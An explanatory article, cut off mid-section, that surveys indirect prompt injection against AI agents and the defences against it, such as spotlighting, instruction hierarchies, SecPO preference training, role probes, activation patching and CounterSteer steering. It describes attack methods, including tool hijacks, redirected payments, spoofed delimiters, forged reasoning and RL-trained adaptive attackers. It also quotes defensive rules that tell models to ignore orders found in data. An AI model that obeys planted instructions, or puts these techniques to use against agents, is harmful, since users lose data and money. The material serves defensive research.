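# Separating trusted and untrusted computation in AI agents, inside and outside the model

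## How text from outside takes control of an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Agents sort email, book travel, pay bills and write code. These jobs involve reading text that strangers may have written, such as web pages, messages, invoices and comments on a code repository. In an indirect prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in content an agent will read, and those instructions change what the agent does. Researchers and companies have proposed two families of defence. One changes the model's internal computation so that it does not treat text from untrusted sources as instructions to follow. The other leaves the model unchanged and uses the surrounding software to limit what the agent can do if the model follows planted instructions.

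### The agent loop

The software surrounding the model is called the harness. Anthropic's guide *Agent Harness Design* (2026) uses the term for the loop, the tools, prompt management and the guardrails.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay a plumber's bill that arrived by email. The harness offers the model a tool named `read_email`, which returns a message, and another named `send_payment(recipient, amount)`. It also offers `forward_email`, which this errand does not need. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex handles a request, and a payment would go much the same way:

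1. The harness writes a prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request.
2. Software converts the prompt into tokens. These are words or fragments of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary.
3. The model produces new tokens one at a time. Here they spell out a request to call `read_email`.
4. The harness runs the tool and appends the text of the email to the prompt.
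5. The model runs again on the longer prompt and requests `send_payment` with the plumber's account number and the sum of 180 euros.
6. The harness makes the payment and appends the confirmation. The model writes a closing message to the user, and the loop ends.

The model has no direct access to the bank. It only outputs a tool call as text in a set format. As Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the application is still responsible for running or refusing the call. The application can therefore check every action the model chooses before it takes effect.

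The harness also has a record of the text's provenance, meaning which source each piece came from. Because it fetched the email, it can mark exactly where the email's span (its continuous run of tokens) begins and ends. The model receives no equally reliable record. At every step the harness flattens the conversation into a single string, in which labels such as "user" and "tool" are just more tokens. Models often misidentify the source of text in their input.

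### What happens inside the model

A model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, and the running total across layers is called the residual stream.

Tokens exchange information through attention, for which Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, give the standard formula. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. From every hidden state a head computes a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, it compares the query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of each token $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values $v_j$ in those proportions:

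$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query vector. The causal mask sets each token's weight on later tokens to zero, so attention at each token uses only that token and the ones before it.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split this sum by source, with $T$ for the trusted positions and $U$ for the untrusted ones:

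$$o_i = \sum_{j \in T} a_{ij} v_j + \sum_{j \in U} a_{ij} v_j$$

When the model is about to write the payment's recipient, the user's request contributes to the first sum and the email to the second. The two sums are added into one vector, and every later step uses the total. The formula for $a_{ij}$ has no term for the source of token $j$. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) treats this omission as the root of the vulnerability and proposes adding such a term.

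The user's request comes before the email in the prompt, so the causal mask prevents the email from affecting the request's hidden states. For the same reason, the model can compute the keys and values of old text once, store them in a key-value cache and reuse them. Bolin reports that Codex keeps each old prompt as an exact prefix of the next one to allow this reuse. The email's influence begins at its own tokens during prefill, when the model processes the prompt before it starts to write. It reaches everything the model writes afterwards through the cached keys and values. Defences inside the model try to weaken or cut that path, some by editing the email's hidden states and others by reducing the attention weights on its tokens.

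### The attacker and the plumber's bill

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. One of their targets was the chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser. The chatbot could read whatever page the user had open, and they could steer it with text on the page that was invisible to visitors. Attackers have since used the method outside research. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe an incident in *SecPO* in which an attacker opened an issue with a specially written title on the code-hosting site GitHub. A coding agent read the title and ran the attacker's code.

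In the usual threat model, the user is honest and the attacker controls only the content that tools return. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) specifies that the attacker cannot alter the developer's instructions, the user's message, the tool descriptions or the model's text-generation settings, and cannot run code on the servers. Costa and colleagues add that the attacker may observe the effects of some tool calls, for instance by receiving an email the agent sends. Jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model misbehave, are a different problem.

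Chen and colleagues also state the assumption that the agent is told which parts of its input to trust. This is reasonable for tool results, since the harness fetched them, but less so for text that the user pastes in. Greshake and colleagues mention an exploit in which a website slipped a malicious prompt into whatever visitors copied from it. The attacker's words then arrive inside the user's message, so every defence that relies on the harness's labels will treat them as trusted.

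Within the threat model, the plumber's bill can go wrong in several ways.

In a **tool hijack**, the attacker hides an instruction in the email telling the assistant to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address. The model then requests `forward_email`, a tool the user never asked it to use. This is the standard example of prompt injection and the easiest to notice in a log, because the call is unrelated to the user's task.

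**Argument manipulation.** The bill carries the attacker's account number, so the assistant reads one email and makes one payment, as the user wanted, but the money goes to the wrong person. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) discusses the same weakness in a request to send Bob a document. If Bob's address comes from a file the attacker has written in, the attacker receives the document. Some of these attacks contain a planted instruction, such as a note that the account details have changed and the assistant must use the new ones. Others contain only a false number, which might also fool a careful human clerk.

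There is some evidence that models are worse at resisting an attack when its goal is closer to the real task. Gong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *LOCALALIGN*, examined models fine-tuned to resist injections. These models did well when the injected command led to an answer that was wildly out of place, but much less well when it led to a plausible one, such as recommending the third product on a list instead of the first.

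**Delegated authority.** Suppose a user tells an assistant to "do what the email says", and the email contains an instruction to forward the mailbox. It is not obvious that obeying is a mistake, since the user handed over the decision. Russinovich places such cases outside the scope of a defence inside the model, arguing that the model has not confused anyone's role and that the failure concerns who had the authority to give the order. That diagnosis seems right, but the cases are still common because people delegate in milder forms all the time. Costa and colleagues give the example of asking an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app, which it cannot do without taking its next steps from the app's contents.

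### Control flow, data flow and noninterference

Computer scientists distinguish a program's control flow (which actions it takes and in what order) from its data flow (which values pass from one action to the next). In the example of the plumber's bill, the control flow is `read_email` followed by `send_payment`, and the data flow is the account number and amount passing from the email to the payment. A tool hijack changes the control flow, while argument manipulation corrupts only the data flow. Under delegated authority, the user has asked for a control flow that depends on the email.

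The security property that many defences aim for is noninterference. Researchers at SRI, a research institute in California, developed the theory in the 1980s for military computers, where it meant that nothing a user with secret clearance did could influence what an uncleared user saw. For agents the worry often runs the other way, from untrusted text into trusted decisions. Write $C(r, e)$ for the sequence of tools the agent calls, given the request $r$ and the email $e$. The control flow is free of interference from the email if

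$$C(r, e) = C(r, e') \quad \text{for every pair of emails } e, e'.$$

Language models choose their tokens partly at random, so the strict requirement is that changing the email must not change the probability of any sequence of calls.

If the property covered the arguments as well as the sequence of tools, the assistant would have to pay the same sum to the same account whatever was on the bill, so there would be no point in reading it. Covering only the sequence is more practical, but it still rules out some sensible behaviour. If the email turns out to be a receipt for a bill the user has already paid, a sensible assistant pays nothing, which makes its control flow depend on untrusted text.

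Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, argues that noninterference is too strong a requirement for a useful agent. The version discussed there concerns secrets, and requires that nothing the attacker gets back depend on the user's data, whatever the attacker sends. A calendar assistant that tells anyone who requests a meeting when the user is free violates this by design. Designers therefore have to specify which part of the computation they want to protect and which flows they will allow, and defences described as providing noninterference may offer quite different guarantees.

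### Measuring attacks and defences

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It means little without benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes with the defence on and no attack present, because a harness that refuses every tool call has an attack success rate of zero. Russinovich rejects any defence that lowers the rate this way and requires the model to keep acting about as often as it did without the defence.

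Many of the defences report both numbers on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates four settings with working tools: an office with email and calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a text file. Each setting also has its own attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in its setting gives 629 test cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number above 900. The injected text sits where an outsider could have put it, in the body of an email or in a file. After each run, code checks whether the money moved or the message went out in the simulated world. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language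 model as the judge, because an injection that misled the agent might mislead the judge as well. They also report utility under attack, the share of test cases in which the agent finishes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted.

An attack success rate applies only to the attacks tested, so a defence can look strong against attacks written before it existed. Adaptive attacks, which are designed or optimised against the defence they face, can succeed far more often. Shilov and colleagues tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, without any added defence, on InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark in which each test has a single tool result. The benchmark's fixed attacks never succeeded. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a second model to attack GPT-OSS-20B, and its injections succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

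An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a one per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 800 succeeds is above 99.9 per cent. Some studies therefore count a test case as lost if any one of many attempts works. For the same reason, Willison considers stopping 99 per cent of attacks a failing grade in application security.

Attackers also differ in what they can see. With black-box access they can send inputs and read outputs, which is enough to search for better wordings or to train an attacking model. With white-box access they have the model's weights and can compute, token by token, which changes push it towards the action they want. For a commercial model behind an interface, an attacker realistically has only black-box access. Defences inside the model are usually tested on open-weight models, which an attacker can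 download and study, so white-box results matter more for these defences. Russinovich also gives the attacker the exact vector that the defence uses, to test whether its strength depends on secrecy.

### Where the boundary should lie

Chen and colleagues write that developers can build the separation of instructions from data into the model's weights or into the system around the model. The case for building it into the system is partly theoretical. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that a model that infers the source of text from the text itself is guessing from words the attacker chose, and that no amount of training can guarantee a correct guess. Pant and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for any model that processes trusted and untrusted tokens through the same computation. However, they exempt models with hard masks that prevent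 certain tokens from attending to others, so their theorem does not prove that the separation must be built into the system around the model.

Shilov and colleagues work inside the model, but they too take the trust labels from outside it. In their account, the model doesn't have to work out who wrote what, only route attention according to the labels it receives. Both camps accept that provenance must come from the harness, but they disagree about what should act on it. If the labels feed into attention or the hidden states, the model can still read the bill and reason about it freely, but it is only more or less resistant to orders in the bill. A program that approves or blocks `send_payment` can apply a fixed rule, such as refusing any account number that came from an email, but that rule will also block payment to the honest plumber unless someone approves it.

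Robustness, overhead and verifiability all bear on the choice. Robustness is the attack success rate that remains when attackers adapt to the defence. Overhead includes worse performance when there is no attack, extra computation, engineering work and more approvals required from the user. Verifiability is how far an outsider can establish, by proof or by inspecting code, that untrusted text cannot alter a specified part of the agent's behaviour. It is separate from robustness because, as Dongol observes, a benchmark cannot show that no attack succeeds.

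## Marking untrusted text in the prompt

The simplest way to use the harness's trust labels is to write them into the prompt. The harness marks the plumber's email as outside material, and the developer adds a rule that outside material has no authority. The model is then meant to read the bill and ignore any orders in it. This approach combines the two families of defence. The harness does the marking outside the model, but whether the model follows the rule depends on its internal computation, and therefore on its training.

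### Spotlighting

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to mark a document, together called spotlighting. In each, the developer explains the marking in the instructions and tells the model never to obey anything in the marked text. Suppose the plumber's email begins "Boiler repair: 180 euros".

| Form | What the software does | What the model receives |
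|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | Puts a marker before and after the text | `<<Boiler repair: 180 euros>>` |
| Datamarking | Replaces every space with a marker | `Boiler^repair:^180^euros` |
| Encoding | Rewrites the text in a standard code, here base64 | `Qm9pbGVyIHJlcGFpcjogMTgwIGV1cm9z` |

Delimiting marks only the start and end of the untrusted text, so in a long email an instruction to forward the mailbox may be thousands of tokens from the nearest marker. Datamarking repeats the marker at every word. Encoding changes how the whole text looks, and the model has to decode it while doing the task.

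Hines and colleagues tested these methods on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model. They generated a thousand documents, each containing an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, the attack succeeded in 50 to 60 per cent of cases. A plain warning in the developer's instructions made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1 per cent, and encoding cut it to zero. When the task was to answer questions about the document, the attack succeeded in 8 per cent of cases with datamarking and 1.8 per cent with encoding. Datamarking did not measurably reduce performance on four language benchmarks. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo perform much worse, because the model made decoding mistakes, but had little effect on GPT-4.

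These results are mainly of historical interest. The models are old, every attack was a variation on the same keyword trick, and none targeted the marks. An attack also counted as successful only if it took over the whole response.

Hines and colleagues recommend against delimiting because an attacker who learns the markers can include them in the email and make an order appear to stand outside the marked text. Changing the marker at random for every request helps, since five characters drawn from a set of 20 symbols give 3.2 million possible markers, too many to guess. Datamarking at spaces leaves text without spaces unmarked, so they suggest inserting markers at random points between tokens. For encoding, they warn against simple letter-substitution ciphers, because an attacker could write text that becomes a readable order once the software has encoded it.

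Hines and colleagues compare the underlying problem to early telephone networks, which carried control tones on the same line as callers' voices. Moving the tones to high frequencies stopped accidental interference, but hobbyists learned to imitate them and made free calls. Engineers solved the problem by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Spotlighting resembles the move to high frequencies. In 2024 the researchers saw no straightforward way to give existing language models a separate channel for instructions.

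They also admit that they don't clearly understand why spotlighting helps. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's models, tested a version that inserts a marker every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of emails. It found that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an injection, while leaving the text clear enough to summarise. If that is right, the markers helped more by garbling the attack than by showing the model where the text came from, and an attack whose wording survived the garbling would face little resistance.

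### Training models to respect the marks

Spotlighting relies on a convention that may never have appeared in the model's training data. Model developers can instead choose a fixed convention and train the model to follow it. Chat models already have one, in which tags mark the roles of developer, user, model and tool. If an outsider types an imitation of a tag, software normally converts it into ordinary tokens.

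In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy over these roles, in which the developer's message outranks the user's, and the user's outranks anything a tool returns. If the plumber's email contains an order that conflicts with the request to pay the bill, the model should follow the request.

Chen and colleagues describe structured queries, or StruQ, which separate instructions from untrusted data by giving the data its own type of message. The developers then fine-tune the model on examples with simulated injections in the data, so that it learns to answer only the trusted request. In the payment example, the request would go in a user message and the email in an "input" message. A well-written library keeps the email inside its message, but an attacker can still write text that looks like the start of a new one.

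SecAlign trains the model on a comparison between two responses. To make a training example, the developers take a request with some accompanying data and insert an unrelated instruction at the beginning or end of the data. The undefended model's answer to the real request becomes the preferred response, and its answer to the inserted instruction becomes the rejected one. Training raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to the undefended model. In Meta-SecAlign, a later version, the gain $g(y)$ measures how far training has raised the log-probability of a response $y$:

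$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{inj}}) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x_{\text{inj}})$$

Training then minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here $x_{\text{inj}}$ is the prompt with the injection, $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and $\pi_0$ is the probability that the undefended model assigns to it. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model in training stays to the undefended model. The method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which developers also use to make models more helpful.

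Chen and colleagues identify a flaw in using DPO for this purpose. The loss ties the new model to the undefended model's behaviour on injected prompts, which is exactly the behaviour that needs to change. Their method, SecPO, ties it instead to an ideal model that responds to an injected prompt as if the injection were absent:

$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{inj}}) = \pi_0(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

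This has the form of a noninterference condition, although training only approximates it. No such ideal model exists, but the developers can compute the right-hand side because they made each injected prompt from a clean one. They replace $x_{\text{inj}}$ with $x_{\text{clean}}$ in the undefended model's term in the formula for $g(y)$.

Suppose the plumber's email contains an injection, and the undefended model pays the bill with probability 0.1 and forwards the mailbox with probability 0.9. Without the injection, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.001. At the start of training, both gains are zero under DPO because the new model and the undefended one are identical. Under SecPO, with $\beta = 0.1$ as in the paper, the number inside $\sigma$ is about −0.9, and the example's gradient is about 1.4 times as large as under DPO. The gradient doesn't increase for an injection that leaves the undefended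 model's preferences unchanged, so SecPO trains harder on injections that work.

The other change in SecPO is training on stronger attacks. For each example, one language model proposes injections, the model in training responds, and a judge scores the result. The search tries 240 candidates and keeps the best. Training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model this way took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors. Chen and colleagues then reused these injections to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B.

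SecPO, the newer loss, has little room to improve on Meta-SecAlign against simple fixed attacks. In an instruction-following test, injections succeeded 98.9 per cent of the time against the undefended Qwen model, 2.9 per cent against Meta-SecAlign and 1.8 per cent against SecPO. On AgentDojo the rates were 26.9, 2.2 and zero per cent, but the harness also repeated the user's request in those runs, so training does not account for all of the reduction. The methods differ more on a harder set of agent tasks, where the rates were 50.8, 45.9 and 7.6 per cent. This set includes 481 cases in which the injection closely resembles the user's task, such as asking for a plausible but wrong diagnosis when the user wants a diagnosis. In those cases, injections succeeded 55.1 per cent of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 12.3 per cent against SecPO. Attacks that adapt to the trained model succeed more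 often, especially against Meta-SecAlign.

DefensiveTokens, another method from this research group, adds a handful of new tokens to the model and trains only their input vectors, leaving the model's weights unchanged. A developer puts the tokens at the start of a prompt that will contain untrusted text and can leave them out otherwise. The developer needs access to the model's input vectors, or a provider willing to add the tokens, because an ordinary commercial interface accepts only text.

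### How models tell who is speaking

All this training assumes that a model can learn to rely on the tags. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that current models rely much more on how the text sounds. They distinguish two ways a model can resist an injection. It can recognise that an order in tool output has no authority, whatever its wording, or it can recognise a familiar attack, which works only until someone finds unfamiliar wording. They believe today's defences mostly rely on the second.

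To measure the role a model assigns to text, they built role probes. Tags and style go together in ordinary conversations, so a classifier trained on conversations might learn style alone. The researchers therefore took passages of non-conversational web text and wrapped each passage in the tags of five roles: the developer, the user, the model's reasoning, its answer and tool output. The words were the same in all five copies, so only the effect of the tags could distinguish them. They then trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict the role from a token's hidden state $h_t$. One of its outputs is

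$$\text{CoTness}(t) = P(\text{reasoning} \mid h_t),$$

where CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. "Userness" and "Toolness" are the equivalent scores for user text and tool output.

The probes worked on real dialogue, which was not in their training data. In a conversation about growing tomatoes, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85 per cent, and 83 per cent after the researchers removed all the tags. When they wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, the reasoning's CoTness was 85 per cent and its Userness only 2 per cent. In four models, text written by real users but placed inside tool tags had a Userness of 76 to 88 per cent and a Toolness of no more than 20 per cent. A model could therefore represent an order in the plumber's email as the user's if it sounds like the user, even inside a correct tag.

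Ye and colleagues also tested whether style affects behaviour. In a jailbreak test, they added forged reasoning, written in the target model's own style, to a harmful request. When a second model rewrote each forgery to keep the argument but remove the distinctive style, the average attack success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent and average CoTness from 79 to 29 per cent. In a separate test with the forgery hidden in a web page, agents tried to leak a secret file in 56 to 70 per cent of runs. In *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, the same researchers (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) report that leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They suspect that these models have learned to distrust their own reasoning, which would make that reasoning a less reliable guide to what the models do next.

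For ordinary injections, the researchers placed the same command inside 212 different wrappers, some of which just labelled it as the user's words. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70 per cent in the group with the highest.

One criticism is that the probes show only a correlation. The rewriting experiment establishes that wording affects whether an attack works, but rewriting changes many things at once, and the role score might change along with the real cause without being part of it. Showing that the role signal matters would require changing it while leaving the text alone. Evidence from such experiments is mixed. Russinovich found that steering along a role direction changed attack success on one model but not on another.

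Yu, Xing and colleagues (*Readable Before Actionable*, 2026) make the same distinction between reading a signal and finding where to intervene usefully. They gave models an identical command either as a request to carry out or as part of a note to summarise, with and without quotation marks. Even when they reversed the link between quotation marks and role after training, a classifier using the hidden states scored 0.924 for one model and 0.918 for another, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508. So models can represent the difference between an order and quoted material when honest wording makes it clear. However, editing the role signal changed the choice of tool only when the edit was made in later layers than those where the signal first became readable.

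Ye and colleagues seem to go too far when they write that the role boundary does not exist in the model's internal representations. Their more practical claim, that a correct tag often fails to determine how a model treats text, has better support. None of the four models they compared was trained with a dedicated message type for untrusted data, so the claim may not apply equally to models that were. They suggest using role probes to test whether a defence changes how a model represents roles or merely teaches it more attack patterns. This would be a good test of SecPO, because either explanation could account for its resistance to kinds of attack absent from its training.

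### Delimiters and reminders in working agents

Marking is easy to adopt, whatever the mechanism. Spotlighting requires only control over the prompt, so it works through any API, including those of closed commercial models. It adds little delay because it makes the prompt only somewhat longer and doesn't call a second model. Delimiters add a few tokens, and Base64 lengthens a text by a third. The developer does not have to redesign the agent's tools or permissions. A trained defence requires more work from the model's provider, but an application can then use the model much like any other and add further defences around it.

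*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested marks and reminders on agents that work through a computer's command line. The injections were in places such as files, file names and terminal output. Without defences, attacks succeeded in an average of 19.6 per cent of runs across 19 models. The study compared defences on five models, using a selected subset of 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. Without defences, attacks on this subset succeeded in 58.2 per cent of runs.

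Delimiters that named the source of each result lowered the rate by 32.5 percentage points. A different method lowered it to 14.3 per cent by putting brackets around the user's task, telling the agent to follow only the bracketed text, and repeating this rule after every result. The delimiter condition also included a reminder each time, so the experiment does not isolate the delimiters' effect. It suggests that marking the trusted request, and often reminding the agent to follow only that, may work better than delimiting everything else.

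The effect on ordinary work varied between models. With the repeated reminders, a language model acting as judge scored task completion 42.4 points higher for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but 16.9 points lower for Gemma-3-12B. Delimiters lowered the score by 18.3 points for Gemma and 3.6 points for GPT-4o-mini.

The attack success rates also need caution. The attacks were fixed and written by hand, not adapted to the defences. The judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which human annotators decided the agent had complied with an injection, although the sample deliberately included many difficult cases. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed successful attacks in the commercial harnesses Claude Code and Codex, only 22.4 per cent succeeded again.

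The benchmark also provides an independent test of training as a defence. On a broader set of tasks, Meta-SecAlign lowered the attack success rate from 25.8 to 11.5 per cent for a small Llama model and from 29.6 to 7.8 per cent for a large one. Nguyen and colleagues also tested two defences that check the agent's commands in software, and neither measurably reduced the rate. But they had to adapt both to an agent that writes free-form shell commands, and they caution that the result does not extend to every version of those designs.

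## Overwriting and editing the model's hidden states

Delimiters and reminders can only influence the model, which may still follow instructions in the email. A more direct defence changes the hidden states from which the model computes its next action. If an order to forward the mailbox affects that action through certain vectors, changing those vectors should block the order's effect, however persuasive its wording. The software that serves the model has to make these changes while the model runs, so the approach is open to people who run open-weight models and companies that serve their own, but not to developers who buy access through an ordinary API.

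Activation overwriting, also called patching, replaces hidden states with vectors from a second run of the model on a prompt without the attacker's text, so the replacement vectors can be trusted. The other methods have no second run and instead edit the hidden states of tokens that the harness recorded as coming from outside. The harness's record can be trusted, but the edited vectors still carry what the attacker wrote, in altered form.

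### Overwriting from a clean run

For the plumber's bill, overwriting would take four steps:

1. The harness builds a clean prompt, identical to the real one except that a harmless email replaces the plumber's.
2. The model processes the clean prompt, and the software saves its hidden states at chosen layers and positions.
3. The model processes the real prompt. At each chosen layer and position, the software discards the hidden state the model has just computed and inserts the saved one.
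4. The later layers continue from the inserted state.

If $P$ is the set of chosen layers and positions, the state of token $t$ after layer $\ell$ becomes

$$\hat{h}_t^{(\ell)} = \begin{cases} h_t^{(\ell)}(x_{\text{clean}}) & \text{if } (\ell, t) \in P \\ \text{the state the layer has just computed} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The causal mask already protects the user's request, so only the email's own tokens and those after them may need repair.

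A toy model with two layers shows the difficulty. It has three tokens: R for the request, E for the email, and A, the last token of the prompt, from which the model chooses its next action. Each hidden state has three numbers measuring support for paying the bill, support for forwarding the mailbox, and information about the plumber's account. R is (2, 0, 0), the malicious email is (0, 6, 4), and A starts at (0, 0, 0). In each layer, A attends equally to R and E and adds half of each vector to its own, while R and E don't change. The model forwards the mailbox if the second number at A ends up larger than the first. In the clean run, E is a blank email with the state (0, 0, 0).

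| Run | A after layer 1 | A after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious email, no defence | (1, 3, 2) | (2, 6, 4) |
| Clean run | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Malicious email, A restored after layer 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 3, 2) |
| Malicious email, A restored after both layers | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |

Restoring A after layer 1 removes every trace of the email from it, but in layer 2 A attends to the email again and gains another (1, 3, 2). The attacker's number is now 3 instead of 6, which is still high enough for the attack to succeed. Restoring A after layer 2 as well stops the attack. However, the model now supports paying the bill but has no account number, because the number arrived by the same route as the attacker's order.

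This dilemma is general. A real model has dozens of layers, and every token it writes attends to the email's cached keys and values again. An injection may use any of these routes that the software leaves open. Closing all of them makes the model's output exactly what the clean prompt would have produced, which the harness could have achieved by deleting the email. A clean copy of the bill, with the right account number and no injection, would solve the problem, but the defence would be unnecessary if the harness could produce that copy.

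Overwriting a few states could still work in practice if the model's decision depends heavily on them. Tai (2026), in *Selection-Aware Diagnostics for Chain-of-Thought Answer Hijacking*, tested a similar idea on arithmetic rather than prompt injection. Tai took word problems that a model solved correctly and added misleading material that made it answer wrongly. Tai then overwrote the hidden state at one layer, for only the first generated token, and counted how often the right answer returned.

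The results depended on the kind of misleading material. When Llama 3 8B had seen worked examples with wrong answers, a state from the clean run restored the right answer in 63 per cent of 30 cases, compared with 23 per cent for random numbers of a similar size. When the material was a distracting riddle, the clean state worked in 38 per cent of 60 cases and the random numbers in 47 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. The content of the clean state seems to have mattered with the wrong examples, but with the riddle, any large enough disturbance may have been enough to move the model away from the wrong answer.

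On another model, Qwen2.5-7B, Tai also reused one state saved from an unrelated problem. This state restored the right answer to the riddle problems in 55 per cent of cases, compared with 61 per cent for a state from the same problem and 39 per cent for random numbers. The defence might therefore not need a clean version of every prompt. But the experiments give no evidence about agents or tool calls, and they show that a successful patch does not prove that trusted information restored the answer. Tests of edits to hidden states therefore need a random edit of the same size for comparison.

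### Training the model towards its clean states

A clean version of each injected prompt is available during training, but not when the model is in use. SecPO uses this clean version as a reference for response probabilities, and activation consistency training uses it as a reference for hidden states. Irpan and colleagues introduced activation consistency training as a defence against jailbreaks, and *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) adapted it to prompt injection.

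The training minimises the squared distance between the hidden states of the model in training, $h^{\theta}$, on the injected prompt and those of the original model, $h^{0}$, on the clean one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \left\| h_t^{\theta,(\ell)}(x_{\text{inj}}) - h_t^{0,(\ell)}(x_{\text{clean}}) \right\|^2$$

The sum covers every layer, but only the positions $\mathcal{T}$ at the end of the prompt where both versions have the same tokens. These are typically about six tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. They contain none of the attacker's words but have attended to those words, like A in the toy model. Because the loss applies after every layer, training also penalises contamination that returns in a later layer. The clean prompt still includes the legitimate data, so the model has to learn to use the bill while ignoring the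 order. A second term in the loss keeps the states on harmless prompts close to those of the original model.

Shah and colleagues trained each of five reasoning models on 500 injected examples and 500 ordinary ones. They compared matching hidden states with training the model to reproduce its own clean answer, including the long reasoning before it. In tests with fixed attacks on single documents, both methods brought attack success close to zero on three models, but neither fully protected Phi-4-reasoning. On GPT-OSS-20B, matching the clean answer worked better in one benchmark, where attacks succeeded 4.4 per cent of the time, compared with 29.6 per cent for matching hidden states. Matching hidden states worked better on GPT-OSS-20B when the attackers were trained against the defended models.

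*Weight-Level Defenses Improve LLM Agent Adversarial Robustness* describes a related method that trains a small set of extra weights on pairs of attacked and harmless agent runs. It moves the hidden states of model-written tokens back towards the user's task when an injection is present.

In jailbreak experiments, Shah and colleagues found that most of the training's effect was to shift the model's hidden states in one direction. Adding a single vector to the original model's hidden states made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting that vector from the trained model's hidden states made it comply again. If a similar vector existed for prompt injection, a developer could apply it directly and skip the training.

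### CounterSteer

Russinovich's CounterSteer is an attempt to find such a vector. Software subtracts it from the hidden states of every token in every tool result while the model processes the prompt. In the toy model, this means editing E instead of A. If the edit changed the email's state from (0, 6, 4) to (0, 1, 4) before layer 1, A would finish at (2, 1, 4). The model would pay the bill and still have the account number, and A could attend to the email in both layers without picking up the order at full strength. This works only if a model stores the order's force separately enough from its content that an edit can reduce the force and leave the content intact.

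The vector has to come from examples. For each model, Russinovich builds pairs of episodes that differ in whether the model follows an embedded instruction. Across the set, the instruction claims different degrees of authority, ranging from none to an explicit statement that it replaces earlier instructions. The voice and the requested action also vary, and in some episodes the surrounding text tells the model to do what the document says. The software records the hidden states over the injected span and averages them. It then compares only episodes that share the same source document, requested action and delegation of authority, so that the vector cannot simply encode the topic. At each layer $\ell$ the candidate direction is the difference between the two averages:

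$$d_\ell = \bar{h}_\ell^{\text{followed}} - \bar{h}_\ell^{\text{resisted}}$$

Two checks eliminate most candidates. A good direction should be similar when fitted to separate parts of the data, and it should distinguish followed from resisted instructions at a level of claimed authority not in the fitting data. These checks only rank the candidates, though. On GLM-4.5-Air, one of the five models, the chosen direction scored about 0.3 for similarity across parts of the data, below the reference value of 0.7, but Russinovich accepted it because it passed the causal test that came next.

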